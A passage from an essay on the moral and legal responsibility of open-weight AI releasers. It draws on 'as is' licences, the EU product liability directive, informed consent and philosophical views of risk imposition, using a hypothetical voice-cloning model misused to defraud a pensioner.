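Sellers can also write the old rule into a contract. According to Chest of Books' *Implied Warranty Part 12*, an extract from a treatise on contracts, selling goods "with all faults" tells the buyer that the seller accepts no liability, even for hidden defects. The treatise makes two exceptions. The seller remains liable if he fraudulently conceals a fault, and the phrase covers only faults that the goods could have while still being what he described. Under American commercial law, the words "as is" can similarly exclude warranties that the law would otherwise imply.

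Software licences adopted this wording. R1's MIT licence and gpt-oss's Apache 2.0 both provide the software "as is", and Apache 2.0 also makes the recipient "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" the work. Such terms are easiest to justify for volunteers, who might never share a useful program if they had to pay for whatever went wrong with it. But commercial vendors use them too. USENIX's *Setting the Stage for a Software Liability Discussion* (2013) notes that only customers with strong bargaining power can reliably push the risk back onto the provider, and that for everyone else the provider's liability can "disappear in a puff of EULA" (end-user licence agreement). An article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* also endorses the complaint that software companies without liability have too little financial incentive to develop and check their products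 rigorously.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum saw these terms as part of a wider problem. In 1996 she warned that computing was eroding accountability, by which she meant people stepping forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, re-examined those barriers for machine learning.

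Helen Nissenbaum called the first barrier to accountability "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose fault a failure was. Pre-trained models make this worse because their developers build them for general use and strangers then apply them to particular tasks. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't specify the intended use clearly enough may share the blame for the resulting harm. Candid disclosure should therefore reduce a releaser's share of the blame, at least for harms caused by a recipient's misunderstanding.

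The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning, since every statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can dismiss any missed tumour as one of the errors they predicted. Published risk figures can provide the same excuse. If the speech company reports that testers removed the watermark in half of their attempts, it may come to regard each fraud as already accounted for, when it should ask whether half was acceptable.

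People can also blame the computer itself, the third barrier, although a computer is no more a moral agent than a bullet is.

Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, "ownership without liability", concerns "as is" terms. She observed that the software industry was strengthening its property rights while using licences to avoid liability, so owners kept the profits and users bore the losses. Cooper and colleagues find that the pattern has persisted and give further examples. Some vendors cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. Makers of robots and self-driving cars blame the human operator, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Companies treat the data on their servers as their own, although the rules on who is liable for a breach remain unclear. The industry also persuaded the US Congress that legal constraints would stifle innovation. Cooper and colleagues insist that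 escaping legal liability does not free anyone of moral responsibility.

An open-weight release only partly fits this description. DeepSeek gave up most of its control over R1 when it adopted the MIT licence, and any auditor can examine the weights. The complaint about ownership is therefore much weaker, though the licence still denies liability. A releaser that keeps more control, for example through a custom licence that forbids certain uses, comes closer to what Nissenbaum criticised.

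Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for a range of harms to which many parties contribute. Whoever was best placed to prevent the harm would then pay for bad luck, instead of the victims. With open weights, that would sometimes be the releaser and sometimes the deployer.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and the law firm Covington (2025) lists AI and other software among the products newly covered. Under Article 15, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person, so an "as is" clause is no defence to such a claim. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

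The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. Disclosure does not affect the exemption, so a careless hobbyist can qualify even where a scrupulous company may not. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software even though the original developer is not. If a university laboratory had published the speech model for research, the laboratory would probably be exempt, and the firm that built the app would be liable for the model's defects.

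A company that gives away weights to promote its paid services is a harder case. It is also uncertain whether open weights are enough to make a model open source under the directive. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, quotes the directive's description of open source software, which refers to openly shared source code. The site also quotes a corresponding definition for AI models, which explicitly mentions weights.

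Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished and twelve more had draft legislation.

Even where the directive applies, the pensioner could not use it to recover her savings. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover lost money, as *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) notes of companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it, and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced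 AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Members of the European Parliament were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

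## Informed consent: what a warned recipient gives up

*Caveat emptor* is a principle of trade, where each side looks after its own interests. Informed consent comes mainly from medicine, where the party asking for it has to do much more. A surgeon has to explain an operation and check that the patient understands it, while a car dealer can usually leave the customer to read the brochure. If downloading a model after a candid warning amounts to informed consent, the releaser has a better defence than *caveat emptor* could provide.

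This defence rests on *volenti non fit iniuria*, the principle that a person is not wronged by what they consent to. Schaber (2020), in *The Volenti Maxim*, adds the usual condition that the consent must be valid. A surgeon does not wrong a consenting patient by cutting her open, though the same cut without her consent would be an assault. A defender of the releaser would argue similarly that the speech company did not wrong the firm that read its warnings and built a voice app anyway.

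### Whether a download meets the conditions

Informed consent requires competence, understanding and voluntariness as well as full disclosure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Informed Consent*, gives a longer list by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which also includes authorisation, the act of giving permission for the chosen plan.

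The firm clearly meets the *competence* condition. Adults who run a business can weigh a risk, and competence in this sense does not require expertise in machine learning. A gifted fourteen-year-old who downloads the same file is a more doubtful case. So is a company whose engineer reads the model card but never passes the warning to the manager who approves the launch, although doing so is arguably the company's responsibility.

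*Voluntariness* is almost as easy to establish. Nobody threatens the firm, and free weights are not so attractive that they prevent it from thinking clearly. A small firm can consent voluntarily even if it cannot afford any other model. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a rich patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can still validly consent to take it. Some philosophers conclude that a lack of alternatives invalidates consent only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. Publishing a model gives the firm an option it did not have before.

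The law has used three standards for disclosure. One, the professional standard, requires whatever people in the field customarily mention, which would demand very little of releasers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only general statements such as "may generate harmful content", so a releaser who copied that phrase would be following custom.

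The individual standard requires disclosing whatever the particular recipient would want to know, and a releaser can't find that out for thousands of strangers. The remaining standard, which requires disclosing what a reasonable person would find relevant, suits a release best. A reasonable app builder would want to know how easily a customer could remove the watermark, so this standard comes close to requiring candid disclosure.

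Even a candid disclosure may not reach people who download a modified version of the model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from others. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that suggests automatic generation. Length is a crude measure, since a short card can link to a thorough one. But the problem extends beyond a handful of downloads, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification from the original.

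Disclosure does not guarantee *understanding* either. Participants in medical trials often don't understand that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial aims to produce knowledge and not necessarily to treat them. A deployer could similarly mistake a releaser's tests of the model for evidence that its own app is safe. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, consent is valid only if the person understands what she is authorising. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can still be valid when the person does not understand everything the other party ought to disclose. These positions are compatible. The firm must understand that the model copies strangers' voices and that others can remove its safeguards, but it need not follow every detail of the testing.

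### Consenting to uses that nobody can list

A patient usually consents to a particular operation, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a related "scope problem" for people whose data goes into a model. A voice actor might let a company use his recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could also imitate him endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that he can give informed consent, because he cannot foresee everything the model might make him appear to say.

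A deployer is in a better position than the actor because it controls what it builds, such as a voice app or an audiobook reader, and needs to understand only the risks of that product. It can also delete the model if it changes its mind, whereas the actor can hardly remove his voice from a model already trained on it.

The firm still can't foresee everything the model will do inside its product. Bioethicists usually disapprove of *carte blanche* consent, in which a patient agrees in advance to whatever the doctor thinks best, but they accept some consent to the unknown. Since 2018, American regulations have let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial. And if research on a drug is at too early a stage for anyone to know its side effects, that ignorance does not invalidate a patient's consent.

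By the same reasoning, the firm can accept unknown dangers if the speech company admits there may be some and explains what it did not test. But the firm has not accepted a danger that the company knew about and concealed by saying only that the model "may behave unpredictably".

### What the firm authorises

A download fits the authorisation condition worst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who consents allows somebody else to do something to her, as a patient allows a surgeon to operate. But the speech company published its model before the firm came along, and does nothing to the firm afterwards. The only permission involved is the one the firm receives through the licence.

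The licence may not require the firm to agree to anything. Chae and colleagues explain that standard open-source licences are one-sided grants of rights, which take effect without the user accepting them. Permissive licences of this kind covered 61.4% of the models in their sample. A usage policy, by contrast, generally binds only those who have agreed to it or had adequate notice of it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Only 21.2% of the models had a usage policy.

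The defender can reply that consent need not be explicit. A patient who silently holds out her arm to a nurse with a syringe has consented to the injection. But her gesture means this because they both know the convention, and there is no comparable convention that downloading a file means giving up any complaint about it. A hosting site could establish one by making users confirm that they accept named risks.

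Even then, the firm would be accepting a danger that comes with its own use of the model, not permitting the company to do anything. *Volenti* applies here only if knowingly running a risk has the same moral effect as permitting an act. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon spent decades studying why choices have such effects.

### Scanlon's two accounts of choice

Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, describes someone rushing to finish a project when his computer demands a software update. He clicks "Agree" without reading the small print, and later wonders what would follow if the terms had assigned half his income for life, and his whole estate, to Bill Gates. The joke works because people believe that clicking "Agree" can change what they owe one another.

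On what Scanlon calls the *will-based view*, consent itself makes the result legitimate. People have a moral power to give up their rights, and they exercise it whenever a choice really expresses their will. Ignorance and coercion prevent a choice from doing so, so Gates gets nothing from someone who had no idea what he was agreeing to. The view seems to work well for a climber who signs a gym's waiver. He states that he understands the risks of climbing and gives up the claim he would otherwise have had against the gym for injuries on its wall, except those due to its negligence.

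But Scanlon also imagines that his gym is closing down and notifies members that it will give anything left in their lockers to charity after 1 April. He means to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet, then forgets. He never decided to give them up, yet the owners may dispose of them, in large part because the notice gave him a choice, even if he never made one. Similarly, Scanlon thinks the climber's waiver can still be valid if he was too busy trying to impress a woman to read the form carefully, provided that he should reasonably have understood what he was signing.

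Scanlon therefore prefers the *value-of-choice view*, which starts from the reasons people have for wanting outcomes to depend on their choices. Ordering their own dinner makes people more likely to enjoy it. A present means more if the giver picked it, and a teenager whose mother insists on choosing her clothes may feel humiliated. The value of a choice depends on the conditions in which it is made, so ordering one's own dinner is worth much less when the menu is in a language one can't read.

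When the only alternative to safety is harm, such as being hit by a bus, people value having a choice because it helps them avoid the harm, not because they want the option of being harmed. A warning is one form of protection, and Scanlon's test is whether a warning gives people as much protection as they could reasonably ask for in the circumstances.

Suppose an engineer at the firm downloads the speech model with one line of code and never opens its model card. On the will-based view, the firm has waived nothing, because nobody there knew of the risk. On the value-of-choice view, the firm may still have no complaint, since a business about to launch a product should expect a model card to exist and read it.

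The second result favors the releaser, but the releaser also has obligations under the same view. If the company hid its watermark tests in an appendix, it gave the firm a poor opportunity to avoid the danger. If the company could easily have made the watermark harder to remove, the firm might reasonably have asked for more than a warning, even if it read every word of the warning.

### The waste, the walker and the woman at the fence

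Scanlon had developed this view in his 1986 Tanner Lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, where he tested it on an imaginary town. Hazardous waste has sat for years in an illegal dump near homes and will eventually seep into the water supply. Officials must dig it up and move it, although this will inevitably release some chemicals into the air.

The city officials choose a disposal site far from where people normally go, and put high fences with large warning signs around both it and the site the waste is coming from. They move the waste when few people are about, wet it down, and carry it in covered trucks. They also warn everyone to stay indoors, especially those who know they are sensitive to the chemicals. Scanlon stipulates that this is as much as anyone could reasonably expect, but a few people still suffer lung damage.

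One man never heard about the danger, despite newspaper stories, mailings, broadcasts and trucks with loudspeakers, and went for his usual walk. A woman heard the warnings but was curious, so she sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence for a better look.

Neither the man nor the woman can complain that the officials did too little, but their cases seem different. The officials can justify themselves to the man because reaching him would have been inordinately expensive. In the woman's case, the expense can seem irrelevant because she knew the danger. Scanlon calls this the *forfeiture view*: someone who knowingly passes up the chance to avoid a harm gives up her right to complain of it. The view does not require her choice to be foolish. Scanlon also describes a woman who carefully decides that, at her age, finishing an outdoor project is worth the danger. She seems just as responsible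 for what happens to her as the woman who climbed the fence.

Scanlon rejects the forfeiture view, which is the philosophical form of the claim that a warned deployer has only itself to blame. He agrees that the woman at the fence has no complaint, but he thinks this is because the officials gave her the opportunity to stay safe, under good conditions and with the other protections in place. The man on his walk never had that opportunity, which explains why their cases differ.

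Scanlon describes another man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decides to run the risk, but he too has no complaint if the officials did enough to warn and protect him, so the decision itself is not essential. A voluntary decision is not always sufficient either, because someone might choose to run the risk when the officials had not done enough for her. People know that they sometimes choose badly, so they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes.

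On the forfeiture view, a releaser need only show that the deployer knew of the danger and went ahead to discharge its responsibility. On Scanlon's view, the warning is one precaution among several, and the releaser must also show that the others were adequate.

### Voorhoeve's choice of policies

In Scanlon's case, the officials have already acted. Voorhoeve changed the case in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007) so that they must still choose between two policies. Under Inform Everyone, every resident receives a standard warning, but the officials can predict that one person, Curious, will visit the site because the warning interested her. Under Vivid Warning, they pay for frightening pictures that would keep even Curious at home. This leaves less money for distribution, so one resident, Walker, will never hear of the danger. The officials don't know in advance who either person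 will be. Voorhoeve later adds a third policy, Low Emissions.

| Policy | What happens to Walker | What happens to Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | Receives the warning and stays healthy | Receives the warning, visits the site and suffers severe, permanent lung damage |
| Vivid Warning | Never hears of the danger and suffers severe, permanent lung damage | Receives the warning and stays healthy |
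| Low Emissions | Never hears of the danger and coughs for a week | Receives the warning and stays healthy |

Voorhoeve supposes that most people would prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning because Curious, unlike Walker, could avoid her injury. He cites surveys in which respondents tended to prioritize preventing harms that people can't avoid by choosing well.

Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. If a warning is valuable because it makes harm less likely, it was worth nothing to Curious, since it drew her to the site. Scanlon answers that warnings benefit people in general, and that nobody can be expected to investigate every individual's weaknesses. Voorhoeve replies that the officials don't need to. They already know how a population reacts to different warnings, and governments use such knowledge when they put graphic pictures on cigarette packets.

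The forfeiture view explains the preference, and Voorhoeve thinks it survives Scanlon's objections. The forgetful man is not a counterexample, because on this view a knowing choice is sufficient but not necessary for losing one's complaint. Negligence may also be sufficient.

Voorhoeve thinks the Low Emissions policy shows the real fault in the forfeiture view. Under this policy the officials cover the excavation, so the escaping particles cause only a brief cough and there is nothing for Curious to see. Because of the expense, Walker again gets no warning. On the forfeiture view the officials should still choose Inform Everyone, since Walker could complain about his cough but Curious could not complain about her ruined lungs. Voorhoeve finds this implausible because it leaves out how bad it is to put someone where she is likely to make a disastrous choice.

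On Voorhoeve's own *potential value of opportunities* view, the officials should judge an informed, capable person's situation by her options and by how strongly she is disposed to choose well among them. If they can't reasonably expect someone to avoid a harm, they should consider only how he ends up. Under Inform Everyone, Curious has a dangerous opportunity, but she is still better off than Walker under Vivid Warning, who is certain to suffer lung damage and has no chance to avoid it. Her position is worse than a week's cough, though, so the officials should choose Low Emissions if they can. Voorhoeve admits that the comparison with the cough is a judgement about magnitudes, and that a less serious danger to Curious could reverse it.

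Releasers face similar choices. A short notice on every download page resembles Inform Everyone, while a detailed report with alarming figures that fewer people find resembles Vivid Warning. A releaser can usually provide both, because publishing text online takes little effort. The comparison with Low Emissions matters more. If the speech company has one month left before release, Voorhoeve's reasoning favours making the model worse at copying strangers' voices over improving the model card, at least if changing the model would turn a grave danger into a minor one.

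### Stemplowska's doubts about warnings as protection

Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, doubts that even Curious loses her complaint. She observes that people like Curious exist. When a tsunami from Chile was due to reach Sydney in 2010, hundreds of people waited for it on the beaches despite widespread warnings, and some swam towards it. She assumes that causes from before a person's birth make all her actions inevitable, and asks whether a warning could then have protected someone who was always going to ignore it.

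In Stemplowska's account, Scanlon answers by comparing warnings to vaccines. If a vaccine is 95% effective and nobody can tell in advance for whom it will fail, everyone who receives it gets some protection, including those who later fall ill. A warning protected Curious in the same way, while Walker is more like someone who received a placebo.

Stemplowska gives three replies. First, one can often tell in advance who will ignore a warning. Telling a two-year-old that the biscuit in the cupboard is poisoned, for instance, does not protect her. Second, the warning itself led Curious to go to the site, so a better comparison would be a vaccine that always prevents the disease but drives 5% of recipients to suicide, and those recipients would surely have a complaint. Third, she argues that the 95% effective vaccine protects people no better than a lottery in which 95% receive a perfect vaccine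 and the rest a placebo, since everyone has the same chance in both cases before the doses go out.

She proposes a narrower rule, under which people lose their complaint when they invite harm without caring that others will have to bear unfair burdens. Her examples include people who text while driving in countries with public healthcare. Under this rule, a firm that skipped basic checks because it expected others to bear the consequences would lose its complaint, but a firm that tried to be careful and misjudged the danger would keep it.

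The last result depends heavily on Stemplowska's assumption about causes. Someone who thinks the firm could really have chosen otherwise can simply treat it differently from Walker because it had an alternative and he did not. Her comparison with a small child is also less apt for a company, which can postpone a launch or hire an adviser, than for an impulsive hobbyist. But her point that warnings can attract people still applies. A releaser who expects some recipients to see the listed dangers as useful features can't count the list as protection against those recipients.

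### What corresponds to the fences and trucks

The officials in Scanlon's town put up warning signs, but they also chose a remote site, built fences and covered the trucks. Safety engineers similarly remove a danger by design or guard against it before they rely on warnings. A model card is equivalent to the signs, so a releaser who wants to use the officials' defence also needs equivalents of the other precautions.

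Wetting down the waste and covering the trucks reduced how much of the chemical escaped. The speech company could similarly train the model to work well with a few licensed voices and poorly with others. Choosing a remote site resembles giving the weights only to vetted researchers, at least at first. Moving the waste at a quiet hour resembles delaying publication until a tool for detecting the model's output is ready.

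Visitors to the waste site could not remove the fence, but recipients of open weights can remove a watermark or a trained refusal. The company therefore can't rely on its barriers as heavily as the officials could, which gives it more reason to reduce the danger before publication.

The officials also needed to remove the waste. They did not create it, and it would eventually have poisoned the town's water if left alone. Scanlon's justification of their policy begins with the importance of removing it. The speech company, by contrast, made its model, and no disaster follows if it keeps the weights private.

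Necessity may be too strict a test, since people accept many risks for benefits they could live without. A speech model might help researchers, or people who have lost their voices. But the company has to show that publishing the weights serves such a purpose well enough to justify the danger, when it could instead offer the model through its own servers. It might argue that the release adds little risk because equally capable models are already available, but then the release may also add little benefit.

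### The claims a warned deployer waives

Suppose the speech company passes these tests. Its purpose was good, it took reasonable precautions, and it disclosed the risks candidly. The firm launches its app, customers strip out the watermark as the company predicted in the model card, a newspaper reports it, and half the subscribers leave. The firm has no good complaint against the company for those losses, just as a buyer has none about a disclosed flaw under *caveat emptor*. The firm knew of the danger and had as much protection as it could reasonably ask for. The forfeiture view and the views of Scanlon and Voorhoeve all support this result, though Stemplowska would want to know more about the firm's attitude.

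The waiver covers little beyond harm to the firm itself from the disclosed risk. If the company knew that the model sometimes reproduced private recordings from its training data and left this out of the card, the firm never accepted that risk. The firm also didn't accept the results of the company's carelessness. Scanlon's climber gives up claims for injuries that are nobody's fault, but he keeps his claim if the gym forgot to bolt a hold to the wall. Likewise, a firm that reads "we tested the watermark" can expect the test to have been competent.

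The firm may also keep a claim to help. Scanlon points out that a person who recklessly enters the danger area does not give up her right to treatment or rescue by doing so. Stemplowska likewise distinguishes having no complaint about a harm from having no claim to assistance afterwards. If the speech company later finds a simple fix for the watermark, it can't refuse to share the fix merely because the firm had known that the watermark was weak.

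People may be unable to waive some duties owed to them. Schaber argues that valid consent releases others only from duties that depend on consent, so a person can consent to something and still be wronged. Agreeing to become someone's slave is a plausible example. The firm's loss of subscribers is an ordinary commercial setback, so this exception probably doesn't affect its claim for that loss.

A recipient can also lose a complaint against a releaser who is still to blame. Scanlon separates the justification of outcomes from the moral appraisal of people, which concerns how they responded to the reasons they had. Suppose the company published its warnings only because its lawyers advised it to, and did not care what happened to the model's users. The firm might still have no claim for its losses, but the company's indifference would deserve criticism.

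Finally, the firm can waive only its own claims, not the pensioner's.

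## Third parties who never see the documentation

The pensioner's position supports the main objection to the argument for discharge:

1. A waiver removes only the claims of the person who gives it.
2. The pensioner gave no waiver, since she had never heard of the speech model.
3. So if she has a claim against the speech company, its disclosure to the firm does not remove that claim.

Both premises are hard to deny. Neither the firm nor the fraudster can waive anything on her behalf, because neither has authority over her affairs, and the fraudster's guilt does not give him any. A more candid model card would make no difference, since she would not have read that one either.

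But the argument does not establish that she has a claim in the first place. The company exposed her to danger without her consent, but that alone can't give her a claim, or every driver would be condemned for endangering pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if actual consent were necessary, residents could veto a stranger's driving through their town and he could veto their coal fires, resulting in "a society of stalemates". The objector therefore has to explain why exposing people to risk needs justifying at all, and what could justify it when they have not consented.

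### Why imposing a risk needs justifying

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek took up the first of these tasks in a 2012 article, *The Moral Significance of Risking*, which Anthony Sebok reviewed for the online law journal Jotwell. Oberdiek considers a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. He thinks someone she narrowly missed could truthfully tell her "your act wronged me", even if he suffered no injury or distress, because he argues that a risk reduces a person's autonomy. Laying traps where someone might walk takes safe options away from him, whether or not he steps on one or ever finds out about them. On this account, imposing a risk is wrong unless it is justified or excused, as it often is.

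Sebok doubts Oberdiek's explanation, which appeals to lost autonomy. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at an unsuspecting diner and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. Afterwards the diner has exactly the options he had before, so it is hard to see what autonomy he lost. A response to Sebok's review adds another difficulty. A gun aimed at someone's chair removes only the option of sitting still, while a device that kills him if he moves removes every other option. Oberdiek's account implies that the device is much worse, but if he means to stay in his chair, it is the gun that endangers him.

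Voice cloning fits Oberdiek's account better than the revolver example does. Once anyone can copy a grandson's voice, his grandmother can no longer safely trust it on the telephone, and she loses that option permanently even if no fraudster ever calls. The pensioner lost her savings, so her complaint does not depend on this account. The account matters more for the many people who were exposed to the risk but escaped harm, and for judging the company's decision at the time it was made, before anyone knew who the victims would be.

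Hansson starts from a similar position, holding that people have a *prima facie* right not to have others put their health or property at risk. Stronger considerations can override such a right, but he adds that overriding it need not cancel it altogether. If he is correct, a company whose release was justified could still owe something to the people it endangered.

Critics of a right against risk imposition think it would forbid all ordinary activities. Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), examines two ways to avoid this. One is to set a threshold, so that very small risks violate nobody's rights. The other is to let people override the right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection seems fatal unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Hansson explains that this is difficult because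 theories of rights traditionally forbid stealing even a penny, so they offer no principled point at which a chance of harm becomes too small to count.

### Hypothetical consent

One substitute for actual consent is to ask whether the pensioner would have agreed to the release if the company had asked her beforehand. But people deal with risk differently. A cautious person might refuse any release that could lose her her savings, while a more adventurous one might accept it for cheaper and better software. Hansson argues that nobody has found a single rule for decisions under risk that everyone in an imaginary negotiation would follow.

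A theorist could stipulate that all the negotiators follow the same rule, such as maximising their average gain. They would then agree, but as Hansson notes, the rule would justify the outcome, not their agreement. A releaser who says "any reasonable person would accept this" therefore still has to show that the risk is worth accepting, which is what the appeal to consent was supposed to settle.

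### Fair exchange of risks

Hansson reaches his own proposal by correcting a series of simpler rules. If a risk were acceptable whenever the benefit outweighed it, one person could bear all the danger while another took all the gain. Requiring the benefit to go to the person in danger would forbid almost all technology, since someone living in Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving there. Allowing people to exchange risks of the same kind solves the problem for driving, because people exposed to traffic may drive too. It does not help someone who lives beside a factory whose products she never buys and buys from a factory beside somebody else's home.

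Hansson therefore judges the whole pattern of risks and benefits, and he requires it to be fair. Otherwise, a class of workers might bear nearly all the danger and live only slightly better than they would outside society. His final rule permits exposing someone to a risk only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The pensioner doesn't clone voices, so she and the firm don't expose each other to the same risk. She may still gain from open-weight models in other ways. Her hospital might run one on its own computers to keep her records private, and her bank might use one to detect fraud. If so, she has some stake in a system that allows people to publish weights.

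Whether her share is fair is a separate question. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends identifying which of the people affected by a decision are exposed to the risk, which benefit from it and which make the decision, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The speech company decides to publish and benefits from doing so. The firm decides to build the app, hopes to profit and runs some risk of its own, while the pensioner is only exposed to the risk.

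People exposed to a danger often cannot control it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governance bodies such as regulators, not to the groups they considered most vulnerable. The survey's discussion compares these groups to airline passengers and to patients taking medicines, who are also vulnerable to mistakes they cannot prevent. Mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a low tolerance of risk protect passengers and patients, but the discussion describes such mechanisms in AI as "nascent or absent". The survey reports opinions and does not measure harm, but if its description is accurate, Hansson's rule supports driving or flying more firmly than it supports releasing the speech model.

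If we judge a system only as a whole, a careless releaser could excuse its own release by pointing to the benefits of other people's models. It seems better to compare how well the system serves the pensioner with and without this particular model. The release may harm her very little if its marginal risk is low, but the company would need evidence for that.

### Justifying the release to each person

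Contractualists try to justify an action to every individual it affects. Endörfer (2025) applies Scanlon's version in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million people's slight inconveniences cannot together outweigh one person's death. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on somebody else.

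Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when debris from an aeroplane falls on his field. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an accident, so about ten will be injured. Contractualists disagree about whether a principle allowing air travel can be justified to someone in Jeb's position.

The *ex ante* view requires comparing burdens as they stand before the harm occurs. Jeb's burden is then a tiny chance of injury, which is slight compared with what travellers would lose if nobody could fly. The *ex post* view requires giving the injury full weight, since somebody will almost certainly suffer it. Losing an arm is worse than forgoing air travel, so this view appears to forbid flying. Many philosophers find that absurd, though Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the *ex post*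 view as viable.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing the speech model gives each of ten million older people a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $20,000 to fraud. Before any fraud happens, each person's expected loss is 20 cents, and a user who misses out on a helpful app because the company kept the weights private might well lose more than that. But about a hundred people can be expected to lose their savings. On the *ex post* view, their losses count in full, and nobody loses anything comparable by going without an amusing voice app.

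Someone who has lost her voice to illness and could use the model to speak in it again would give up something comparable. The *ex post* verdict therefore depends on who benefits from the release and whether they could benefit without it. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. If the company could serve patients just as well from its own servers, that principle counts against publishing the weights, whichever view of timing is correct.

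The company could accurately describe the danger as either "one in 100,000" or "a hundred people losing their savings". According to Jotwell, Oberdiek argues in his later work that people who impose risks have a moral duty to characterise them in a way they can justify to others. A model card that mentions only "potential misuse" may be enough for a developer who knows what that means, but such a vague description is hard to justify to the pensioner.

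### Net benefit with compensation

In conventional risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Hansson tests this with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, for an expected ten deaths. Sending the repairman has the lower expected harm, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could decide against it because it would be unfair to the repairman.

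Adding up the benefits and harms of a model release has a similar defect, because large benefits to thousands of users could outweigh the pensioner's loss without doing anything for her. Compensation is meant to correct this by passing some of the benefit on to her.

But it matters when she receives the money. In the invented case above, the company could spend the same $2 million by paying 20 cents in advance to each of the ten million people or $20,000 afterwards to each of the hundred victims. Endörfer makes the same comparison for Jeb, who could receive 50 cents beforehand or $500,000 after his accident. He argues that it would be callous to give Jeb 50 cents and then tell him he was owed nothing more. He thinks the *ex ante* view cannot explain why this would be callous, since both schemes have the same expected value before anyone is hurt.

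Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view can't be defended by adding a duty to help Jeb after the accident. If the duty is as generous as full compensation, the *ex post* view would permit flying too, so the *ex ante* view loses the advantage of being less restrictive. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb remains far worse off than he need be. Endörfer also argues that a slightly larger payment in advance would offset people's fear of becoming uncompensated victims. He prefers the *ex post* view, which permits air travel as long as victims receive enough compensation.

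Paying compensation does not always justify imposing a risk. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, fires once at a stranger's legs and pays for any injury. The stranger can object even if the payment would fully make up for the wound. Other harms, such as death, cannot be compensated. Stolen savings are easier to replace, although money may not restore the pensioner's confidence.

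She would also have to show that the fraudster used this model, and a releaser usually can't trace misuse of its weights. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About five of the fifteen patients would be healthy if they hadn't been exposed, but nobody can tell which five. Fraud victims may be in the same position if a new model increases their number and nobody can tell from the recordings which model produced them. A fund that paid every victim of voice cloning would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to set it up and pay for it.

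In all these tests, a warning the firm has read changes what the company can justify to the pensioner only if it also changes what happens to her.

### Protection through the deployer

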